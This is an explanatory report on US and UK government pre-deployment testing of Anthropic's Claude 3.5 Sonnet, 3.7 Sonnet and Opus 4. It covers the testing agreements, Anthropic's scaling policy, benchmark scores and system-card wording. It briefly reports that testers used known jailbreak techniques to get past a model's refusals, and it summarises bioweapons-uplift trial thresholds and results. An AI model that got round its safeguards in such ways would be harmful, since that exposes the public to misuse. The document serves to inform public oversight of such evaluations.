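# Unpublished US and UK government testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

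## The two institutes, their agreements with Anthropic, and how a Claude model is cleared for release

Anthropic is the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. In 2024 and 2025, a US government body and a UK government body tested some of those models for dangerous abilities, such as skill in computer attacks, before Anthropic released them. Testing by an outside body before release is called pre-deployment testing. In November 2024 the two bodies published a joint report on their methods and results for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic has stated that they also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but the two bodies did not publish a joint report on either model. Anthropic's statements about that testing are in each model's system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to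 describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

### The institutes

The British institute began as a government task force in the spring of 2023, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government launched it as the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and listed testing advanced models as the first of its functions. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation. Computer Weekly quoted the department as saying the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

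The US Commerce Department created its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in the same month as the British one, at President Biden's direction, and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) recounts that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The US institute therefore still had its original name when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 came out, while the British one had changed its name earlier in the month of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release.

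TIME put the British institute's public funding at £100 million, around ten times the American institute's budget. It reported in January 2025 that the British institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their public launch. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the total had passed 30 by October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That total covers tests both before and after release.

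Neither institute could block a release in 2024 or 2025. DSIT wrote at the outset that the British institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) repeated this and added that the institute did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to companies or aim to designate any system as "safe". The institute could not legally compel a company to hand over a model or act on a finding. British testing was still voluntary in August 2026, although eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Narayan would not rule out legislation.

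The American institute's access rested on agreements with the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described these agreements as not legally binding. In October 2024 the Biden administration instructed US AISI to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. This order was directed at the institute, and Anthropic still described its own participation as voluntary in February 2025.

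### The testing agreements

On 29 August 2024 NIST announced that US AISI had signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. According to NIST's official summary, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. Each also provides for joint research on how to measure capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

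The summary does not mention confidentiality or publication. Neither NIST nor Anthropic appears to have published the memorandum, so an outsider cannot check whether the institute promised to publish results or keep them secret, whether Anthropic had a right to review a draft, or how long before a release the institute's access had to start. The phrase "major new models" also has no public definition.

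The British arrangement is older and less formal. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak in Downing Street and agreed to give his government access to their models before release. Sunak announced the deal some weeks later as "early or priority access", though nobody had yet settled what that meant technically. TIME reported that British officials then asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, that the companies refused, and that the officials dropped the request after concluding they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

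That left the question of whether a company could watch the tests on its own computers and perhaps adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers would enter no classified information and would use harmless stand-ins for dangerous subjects. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, gave the example of asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. He reasoned that a model that could give detailed experimental advice on the first could also do so on the second. UK AISI ran tests of this kind on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is not public whether the same terms still applied to the two 2025 models. If they did, Anthropic knew only what the institute chose to tell it about the British results.

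Only one memorandum between Anthropic and the British government seems to be public, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, signed it on 13 February 2025, the day before the government announced the institute's new name. Most of it concerns AI in public services, science and the economy. Only one sentence commits the two sides to continue their research collaboration, through UK AISI, on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum has no terms on when the institute receives a model, what Anthropic may keep confidential, or who may publish.

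By its own terms, the memorandum is voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase allows for a separate contract, such as a non-disclosure agreement, but it is standard drafting and does not show that one exists. In March 2026, when a member of Parliament asked about the government's agreements with AI companies, Narayan pointed to the memorandums on the government website for the "full details" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the memorandums do contain the full details, the practical terms of British testing depend on custom and working-level understandings. Otherwise, some of those terms are in papers that the government has not released.

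The best evidence of who decides on publication in the UK is the AI Safety Institute's own policy of February 2024. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to game the tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. That wording leaves the selection to the institute. But the restriction on proprietary information also gives a company some influence, even without a formal veto, because the company is usually the first to say which facts about its product are trade secrets.

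NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary of the 2024 joint report, includes biology findings from the American tests alone, because UK AISI was not publishing its own findings in that domain "at this time". So each institute could withhold its part of a joint exercise while the other published. Whether Anthropic had a say in either decision is unknown.

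Later the British government became guarded even about which models it had received. In January 2026, ministers were asked whether UK AISI had been given early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary", for commercial and security reasons, and that the institute aims to publish results where it can. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the exchange. A system card that confirms British testers had a model therefore discloses more than the government itself would volunteer.

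The two institutes also had an agreement with each other that covered their joint work. In the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, they agreed to test advanced models together and to share research findings and access to models. Agreeing to test together did not in itself commit them to publishing together.

### How Anthropic cleared a model in 2025

Anthropic itself decided whether to release a Claude model, following its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a public commitment to match safeguards to what a model can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force from 15 October 2024, and Claude Opus 4 came under version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025. Both versions set out the same sequence of preliminary assessment, comprehensive assessment and capability decision.

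The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2, the baseline, requires Anthropic to train models to refuse harmful requests, enforce a usage policy, and maintain security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is stricter, requiring safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse and security that protects the model weights from most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups.

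A model moves up when it reaches a capability threshold. The 2024 policy has one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Another covers AI research, and a model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. The 2024 policy set no fixed threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic promised only to keep assessing them, with tests before or after release, so an alarming cyber result from an outside tester would have informed a judgement without automatically moving the model up.

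Anthropic first decides whether a new model needs a full assessment. It does if it is "notably more capable" than the last model that was fully assessed. The policy defines this as either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines raw computation with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. A model below that threshold needs no further testing. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, fell below it, so Anthropic ran the tests in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* voluntarily.

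For a model above the bar, Anthropic must make the case that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, or else treat it as though it had reached one. The evidence must include a map of the likely routes to harm, tests of the relevant skills, a serious effort to draw those skills out, and an informal forecast of how much later improvements would raise the model's scores. Since an attacker might get around a model's refusals or steal its weights, the policy requires tests on "helpful-only" models, Anthropic's term for versions without the safety training that could hide an ability.

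Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes how this worked in practice. The company tested six snapshots, that is, versions of the model saved at different points in its training:

- an early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning
- two helpful-only previews
- two candidates for release
- the model that Anthropic finally released

Anthropic ran the tests in the standard mode and, where possible, in "extended thinking", in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Some snapshots did better on CBRN tasks and others on cyber or autonomous work, and the internal report used the highest score that any of them had reached. The public card mostly gives the final model's scores. Anthropic did not repeat the trials that measure how much a model helps human participants on that final version. Instead, it checked that the final model's automated scores fell within the range of the earlier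 snapshots. Because the snapshots differed, a result that doesn't name its snapshot is hard to interpret, whoever produced it.

The Frontier Red Team, Anthropic's group for dangerous-capability tests, wrote up the findings in a capabilities report. A separate internal group, Alignment Stress Testing, then reviewed and criticised it. One round of reporting and review is standard, but the early results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were complicated enough that the teams went through several. Anthropic also consulted external experts on the final results.

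The final report and the critique went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to make sure the company follows the policy. The two then decided which level of safeguards the model needed, known as the ASL determination. They chose ASL-2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. Government officials have no vote at any stage. If the two decide to release a model, the policy requires them to first share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that can appoint some of the directors.

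### Where an outside finding can enter

The institutes' first chance to influence a release was through the evidence Anthropic considered. Under the 2024 policy, findings from partner organisations and external evaluations "should also be incorporated into the final assessment, when available". Anthropic therefore had to take account of any institute results it had, but this clause did not require it to obtain them or wait for them. The policy also aimed for testing and the decision to finish within about a month of a model reaching the "notably more capable" bar, so a government team with a few weeks of access had to report within that period to affect the outcome.

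Outsiders can also comment on the capabilities report. Under the policy, these comments are generally meant to help with future methods and may arrive after the decision, but for "high-stakes issues" the two decision-makers will "likely" ask for them beforehand. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gave the report to both institutes and to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The institutes could then compare Anthropic's reading of its own results with what they had seen in their own tests.

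A third way an institute can influence a release is by testing the model's safeguards, which is separate from the capability decision. An institute that finds a way around a model's refusals can tell the company, which can fix the weakness before or after launch. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mentions access to non-public tools and details of safeguards for this purpose. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic stated in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, and that their findings had led to changes in its defences. This work can make a model safer without changing its ASL or adding any figures to a system card.

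## The joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. On 19 November, US AISI and UK AISI published *Joint Pre-Deployment Test*, a technical report of nearly 50 pages on the tests they had run before the release. NIST posted a short summary the same day, and UK AISI posted the same text on its website. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the two institutes had never before shared results from parallel pre-deployment tests. The joint report gives the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring rules, the margins of error and a fair number of the institutes' own mistakes. It is the standard of disclosure for comparison with the later tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, which have no published report.

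### An earlier test without a report

UK AISI had already tested one Claude model on its own, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 20 June 2024, two months before US AISI signed its agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's launch announcement said that UK AISI had completed its tests and shared the results with US AISI under a memorandum of understanding. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* adds that the testers had a "near-final model". Neither document gives any of UK AISI's findings or the subjects it tested, and no joint report followed.

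Outsiders had little information about how deep the testers' access was. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, tried to infer it in a June 2024 post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Anthropic had said it used "internal research techniques" to get answers to questions the model would normally refuse. Stein-Perlman took "internal" to mean that UK AISI did not have those techniques, and reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had given any. If so, the model's refusals could have hidden dangerous abilities from the British testers. Stein-Perlman contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. The argument is reasonable, but it relies entirely on what Anthropic did not say.

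When the upgraded model came out in October, Anthropic disclosed about as little about government testing as it had in June. Its *Model Card Addendum* for the release has one sentence on the joint government testing, which appears twice, and no results. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) has much the same sentence. This time, however, the institutes published their own account.

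### What the institutes did

The tests covered four domains: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests in every domain, and the two compared notes on methods and on what the results meant. NIST describes four methods:

- **Question answering:** the model answers questions that have known correct answers, usually with another model doing the marking.
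- **Agent tasks:** the model gets a goal, a set of software tools and a virtual computer, and works step by step until it succeeds or runs out of steps.
- **Qualitative probing:** an expert watches the model at work and looks more closely at where it succeeds and fails.
- **Red teaming:** specialists try to make the model answer requests that it should refuse.

Most of the headline numbers came from agent tasks. At each step, the testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of the tools it could use and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with reasoning and a command. The software ran the command in a sealed-off environment and added the result to the next prompt. A badly built setup can make a capable model look weak, so before the full run, staff tried versions of the setup on a separate set of tasks, read the logs and fixed what they could.

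The institutes compared the upgraded model with three publicly available models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Such comparisons help outsiders judge what a release changes, because a new model adds little risk on a dangerous task if an older public model can do that task equally well.

The results often compare the new model with the "best reference model", but the set of reference models varied between tests. US AISI used all three reference models in its biology and cyber tests, but left o1-preview out of its machine-learning test. UK AISI compared the new model's cyber and software scores only with those of the original Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the safeguard tests used only the original Sonnet for comparison. The institutes had also tuned their agent software mainly for the two Claude models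 to avoid underestimating the new one, and warned that this could create arbitrary differences between models.

### The cyber results

Both institutes used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Scoring is simple because the model either submits the right string or doesn't. Each model had ten attempts at every task, and the main score, Pass@10, is the share of tasks it solved at least once. The institutes chose this score because they reasoned that a real user can often check whether an attempt has worked and keep trying until one does.

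US AISI ran Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of them (32.5%), and the best reference model solved 14 (35%). The upgraded Sonnet's average success rate for a single attempt was 26.5%, compared with 25.8% for o1-preview. US AISI and UK AISI concluded that the differences from the best reference models were smaller than the measurement error.

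The task-by-task results are more informative than the ranking. Cybench records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. No model solved a challenge that had taken the first team longer than 75 minutes. This roughly indicates the upper limit of the models' abilities, but only with this agent software and at most 100 messages per attempt.

UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 it developed privately with outside experts, partly to keep the answers out of models' training data. Reviewers rated the skill each task required. The upgraded Sonnet solved 36% of the "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, which require the skills of someone with one to three years of professional experience, compared with 29% for the original Sonnet, the best reference model. It solved 90% of the easier tasks, which reviewers thought suitable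 for a technical person without security training, compared with 82%.

There were only 14 apprentice tasks, so the models' scores of 36% and 29% correspond to five and four successes. The report measures uncertainty by the standard error, *s*/√*N*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the task scores and *N* is the number of tasks. For five successes out of 14, this is about 13 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the models. Someone who saw only the percentages in the summary could easily mistake the result for a clear advance.

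UK AISI's testers then worked through three of the failed tasks by hand to see how much help the model needed. They gave it hints, and could edit its output or steer it when it got stuck, but it did not complete any of the three. In one task, it consistently found two of three weaknesses but made no progress on the hardest part, even with extra guidance. In another, it could not write a working attack even after the testers supplied the correct strategy and part of the code. This is evidence that the failures were not just due to one missing clue, although three tasks are a small sample. UK AISI did not test social engineering, malware development or knowledge of critical infrastructure.

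### The software and AI development results

These tests addressed a different concern, that a model able to do AI research could speed up the field or help someone build a more dangerous system. US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark. In each task, the model received a machine-learning problem, such as identifying sea creatures in underwater photographs, and had to improve on a starting solution. The testers scored every result on a scale where 0% is the starting solution and 100% is the best human result they could find.

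The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%. The report's summary and main findings give 48% for the best reference model, but its table of results gives 46% for the original Sonnet, which came second. The institutes do not explain the discrepancy. Either way, they found no statistically significant improvement over the original. The difference between the two models varied widely by task. On a task about making a language model run faster, the upgraded model scored 10% and the original 47%.

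UK AISI's tests used families of related tasks, each aimed at one skill. In software engineering, which included repairing faulty servers and debugging code, the upgraded Sonnet succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 64% for the original Sonnet. In general reasoning, which included searching the web and interpreting data, it succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. NIST called these evaluations privately developed, but according to the technical report, UK AISI adapted just over half of the task families from METR, and some of the tasks were public. A model might therefore have seen some of the answers in training.

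The 12-point lead in reasoning is the widest in the published summary, and most of it comes from one of the six groups of reasoning tasks, which UK AISI weighted equally in its average. That group asked the model to work out whether various activities were profitable, and the upgraded Sonnet scored 87% while GPT-4o scored 37%. Without that group, the lead shrinks to about five points. UK AISI also disclosed that it had not run some tasks the intended number of times, and that it might have counted some technical faults as failures by the model.

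Outsiders can make these corrections only because the institutes published the scores behind the averages. If the institutes had reported only that the model did "somewhat better than its predecessor," the statement would have fit the same data, but nobody could have checked it.

### Biology and safeguards

US AISI tested biology with five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. The 1,166 questions covered DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in scientific papers. The benchmark's creators had put the questions to PhD-level experts for comparison. The upgraded Sonnet did much worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, and about as well on tables. It did slightly better than the experts on sequences when US AISI gave it programming tools for handling biological data. The tools made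 a large difference on sequences, which suggests that testing the model alone would have understated what a user could do with it.

These questions are not closely related to the danger that most worried both governments and Anthropic. US AISI said it had measured help with ordinary research and had not tested knowledge of biological weapons. Because the British biology findings were withheld, even this unusually detailed report contains nothing that directly addresses Anthropic's CBRN threshold.

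The safeguard tests produced the least flattering findings. Both institutes used known techniques for getting a model to answer harmful requests, and both got around the safeguards they tested. UK AISI judged that those safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. The institutes added that this matched earlier research on other companies' models, and that they had not assessed protections outside the AI system. They disguised the names and details of the attacks. The two governments were therefore willing to publish a critical finding about a named product on sale, and could do so without giving instructions for the attacks.

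According to an appendix, US AISI graded the model's answers to harmful requests using a helpful-only version of the upgraded Sonnet that Anthropic had not released to the public. An ordinary version might have refused to read the material. The report mentions the helpful-only version only as a grader and describes no capability tests on it. Still, US AISI clearly had some use of a model without the usual refusals, and no one could establish the same about the British test in June.

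### Access, timing and the institutes' own warnings

The institutes wrote that they had "a limited period of access" before the release, but did not say how many days. They expected ordinary users, who would have far more time, to find better ways to draw out the model's abilities and defeat its safeguards. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a well-funded user might have got more out of the model. For both reasons, the capability scores are better read as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

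The report is also slightly unclear about which version they tested. In one place it identifies the model as the version that Anthropic put on sale, but in another it describes a "pre-deployment version" and warns that tests on an updated version might give different results. If the two versions differed, the scores apply to a closely related model rather than to the product itself.

US AISI and UK AISI called their findings preliminary and told readers not to treat them as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. The report does not tie any score to a level of risk that would have justified delaying the model, and it does not record what Anthropic did with the findings. Anthropic decided that the model could stay at ASL-2. It said the upgrade had not triggered the full assessment under its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it had run its own dangerous-capability tests voluntarily.

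Anthropic received the institutes' initial findings before it released the model. The four-week delay therefore affected only the public, who could use the model from 22 October but could not read about the weakness of its safeguards until 19 November. The report does not explain the delay, but writing nearly 50 pages and getting two governments to approve them could plausibly take that long.

### The same model a month later

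OpenAI released o1, the successor to o1-preview, on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their second joint report 13 days later. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers biology, cyber, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. UK AISI again withheld its biology findings. Experts from the National Security Agency and three other US government bodies helped with the US tests.

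o1 performed about as well as the reference models overall, except on Cybench, where it solved 45% of the challenges, against 35% for the best reference model. It solved three cryptography problems there that no other model had solved. On UK AISI's software tasks it did worse than the upgraded Claude, 50% against 67%. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They adapted their software to compensate, and cautioned that a better-optimised version might score higher.

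The full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) uses the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a reference model, so it contains a second set of scores for that model, which the institutes had reported on a month earlier.

| Test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | November report | December report |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks (UK) | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench (US) | 57% | 49% |
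| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 67% |

Two of the four scores moved by eight points or more, in opposite directions. The change in the apprentice score is easy to explain, since the December report counts 13 such tasks instead of 14, and six successes out of 13 is 46%. For MLAgentBench, US AISI had raised the number of attempts from five to ten and the message limit from 60 to 100, and its new results table lists eight tasks, one fewer than before. Chance and small differences between the tested and released versions may also have contributed.

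The December scores also change one of the comparisons. In the November findings, which came with a warning that they were preliminary, the upgraded Sonnet led the MLAgentBench results by a comfortable margin, but o1-preview was not in the test. When US AISI included it in December, the two models tied at 49%. The original Sonnet's score fell from 46% to 30%, although Anthropic had sold that version since June and the model should not have changed. A ten-point difference between two models, or between two reports, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in ability unless the setup was the same.

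### Whether two reports made a norm

The November and December reports were the first to publish detailed joint results under a model's name. In May 2024, UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced headline results from tests of publicly available models. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the institute identified the five models only by colours, so nobody could connect a result with a company. In June, Anthropic named the model that UK AISI had tested, but the findings stayed private.

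Publishing joint reports was arguably becoming standard practice. The two reports share a format, much of their wording and many of their tasks, which suggests that the institutes had built a reusable template. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions that the institute had "begun to operationalise joint testing" with its US counterpart. Both reports end with a plan to expand the tests in further exercises, and both invite comments from other scientists, who would need to see the results. The developers also seem to have left the details to the institutes. OpenAI noted in its o1 system card that the government evaluations were "not included in this report", and Anthropic had confirmed the October tests without giving results.

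But the institutes had promised only to do more testing. Neither report commits them to publish after every joint test, and in its own policy UK AISI promised to publish only a selection. UK AISI has since said on its website that it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. The institute had tested 16 models by TIME's count, but Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, written after the institute changed its name in February 2025, lists only two with published performance tests, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

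In both joint tests from late 2024, the developer confirmed the testing and the institutes published their results within a month of the release. Two reports within 30 days, from institutes that were each about a year old, are too few to establish a duty to publish. Still, someone who read in February 2025 that the same two institutes had tested another Claude model had good reason to expect a third report, although no one had promised one.

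## What the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card says about government testing

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 with a 43-page system card. The card describes the government testing in three sentences near the end, about 80 words in all, and also mentions the institutes' work in a line on chemical weapons. Anthropic had disclosed less about the tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the institutes published their own report on those tests. They published no report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the card's exact wording matters much more.

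### The three sentences

Anthropic first states that both institutes conducted pre-deployment testing "across the domains outlined in our RSP framework". Earlier in the card, it lists those domains as CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities, which chiefly means the ability to do AI research without human help. Anthropic does not say whether each institute tested every domain or whether they divided the work. It also does not call the testing joint, so the institutes may have run one coordinated exercise or two separate ones. Safeguards are not on the list, although testing them produced the most critical findings of the November 2024 report. The sentence does not make clear whether the institutes also attacked the new model's safeguards.

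According to the same sentence, the testing took place under "voluntary Memorandums of Understanding". US AISI signed its memorandum in August 2024. The only public UK memorandum is dated 13 February 2025, 11 days before the release. If UK AISI did not do all its testing in those 11 days, either some of it took place under an earlier arrangement that neither side has published, or Anthropic was using the term loosely for the informal access deal of 2023.

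Anthropic also calls UK AISI the AI Security Institute, a name the institute adopted on 14 February, so Anthropic must have written or revised the passage in the ten days before release. The tests could have taken place earlier.

The system card's most substantial claim about the testing is that it improved Anthropic's understanding of the model's "national security-relevant capabilities", and that Anthropic "drew on this analysis" for the ASL determination. By this account, the institutes' findings were part of the evidence for a release decision, but Anthropic could have written the same words if the institutes had confirmed its own scores, found a dangerous ability it had missed, or found nothing of interest. The Responsible Scaling Policy already required Anthropic to take account of outside findings when it had them, so at a minimum the claim means that Anthropic followed its policy.

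According to the last sentence, Anthropic gave its capabilities report to both institutes and to METR for feedback. METR only receives the report in this passage, though a quick reader could think that three outside bodies had tested the model before release.

### What went in each direction

The institutes gave Anthropic their analysis of the model, but it is not public whether that meant full scores and transcripts, a written summary or a phone call. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, has also tested Claude models, for nuclear and radiological risks, since February 2024. Anthropic says the NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance", to protect sensitive information. A company can therefore rely on government tests without seeing the details. Anthropic says that it does not publish the NNSA results. It also leaves out the two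 institutes' results, but does not say so or explain why.

The institutes' contribution may have been decisive on chemical weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own because it prioritized biology, and it writes that it relies on partners for chemical assessments. The only partners it names for this are the institutes, whose "chemical risk analysis" informed its views. The public has no scores from either Anthropic or the governments for chemical weapons, one of the four categories in the CBRN threshold. It is also unclear whether the institutes analyzed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Anthropic does not name a model in that line and could have been referring to earlier work.

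Anthropic gave the institutes access to the model and a copy of the capabilities report. It left some CBRN thresholds and results out of the public card because it considered them too sensitive, but shared its "complete assessment" with its red-teaming and pre-deployment evaluation partners. On an ordinary reading, those partners include both institutes. If so, the institutes could check Anthropic's reasoning against material that outside readers didn't have.

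Anthropic sent the report to both institutes, but this does not mean they approved it. Anthropic does not say which draft it sent, whether either institute replied or objected to anything, or whether any comments arrived before the decision.

### Which version the institutes tested

Anthropic does not identify which of its six snapshots the institutes received. It refers to testing "of Claude 3.7 Sonnet", which is its name for the final version in its list of snapshots, but it uses that name more loosely elsewhere. For example, it writes that participants in its human trials had access to "Claude 3.7 Sonnet with safeguards removed", which cannot be the version it released.

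The choice of snapshot affects what a test result means, because no single one was strongest in every domain and Anthropic's internal report used the best score for each:

*reported score in a domain = max(score of snapshot 1, …, score of snapshot 6)*

An institute with only one snapshot would get a result at or below that figure, apart from chance variation, even if it used the same tests. Suppose it received the snapshot that was best at biology, while another was best at cyber. Its biology result would fairly measure the most capable version, but its cyber result would be too low. The institute and Anthropic might then appear to disagree about the model's cyber abilities even though both had measured correctly.

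An institute that had only a release candidate, and neither of the two helpful-only versions, would have had to get past refusals to measure what the model could do. Low scores from that institute would therefore be weaker evidence that the model lacked the ability.

The model's behaviour also changed between snapshots. Anthropic's staff noticed that an early snapshot was more willing than previous models to answer ambiguous questions about children. They judged that this fell short of the company's standard and gave the results to the fine-tuning team, which changed the behaviour in later snapshots. Any government test of the early snapshot's safeguards would have been out of date by the time the model was released.

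Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), published later, on 19 March, identifies the versions used in one set of Anthropic's own tests. Participants recruited through the company Sepal AI used two preview versions, including the second helpful-only one. The post also covers the institutes' testing, but again does not name a snapshot.

The system card also omits the dates of the government testing, the length of access, the tests performed, and whether the testers could use the new extended thinking mode. It gives more detail about testing by a private contractor, the consulting firm Deloitte, whose weapons experts tested both helpful-only and standard versions of the model over three days.

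Cybench illustrates the loss. For the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, readers can compare US AISI's result of 13 out of 40 challenges with Anthropic's result of 14 out of the 34 it had set up, though the two tests differ. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reports 15 out of 34, and there is no government figure to compare it with.

### The decision that the testing informed

Anthropic released the model under ASL-2, having concluded that it was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. The published results show a less comfortable margin on some tests than on others. These are the main ones for which Anthropic gives both a threshold and a score:

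| Test | Threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons planning trial, average score with the model | 80% indicates ASL-3 | 50% and 57% in two groups |
| Same trial, improvement over people without the model | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times adds significant risk | About 2.1 times |
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 69.7% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | Beat experts on 17 of 33 |
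| Hard software engineering problems | More than 50% solved | 23% |
| Removing near-duplicate data | 20% of attempts succeed | 13% (4 of 30) |

In the planning trial, participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use a version of the model without safeguards. Nobody produced a convincing plan free of critical failures, which was a large part of Anthropic's case for ASL-2. Still, one Anthropic employee scored 91% with the model's help, and the average scores had wide margins (50% ± 21% for the outside participants).

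The virology result fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for more evidence. The company also no longer considered LAB-Bench, the biology benchmark US AISI had used in 2024, a valid way to rule out ASL-3, because the models' scores had become too high. Some experts thought the model made too many critical errors for an attack to succeed, while others pointed to notable gains in parts of the weapons process.

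The determination was a judgement about mixed evidence rather than a single score, so a government finding could have significantly influenced it. Anthropic thought its next model might well need ASL-3, and it sped up work on classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous requests and answers.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reports that senior safety staff messaged Dario Amodei in mid-February, shortly before the release, worried that without the right safeguards people could use the model to help create bioweapons. According to the fuller version in Bloomberg Businessweek, the Frontier Red Team was at a security conference in Santa Cruz and started new tests in a hotel room with outside experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The team offered to finish within 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take longer.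 After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

Neither institute appears in that story. A magazine profile wouldn't necessarily name everyone involved, so their findings may still have helped raise or settle the concern. The episode shows how late Anthropic was still gathering evidence. If the institutes had finished by mid-February, they could not have considered the last week of tests in their analysis.

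### What became public after the release

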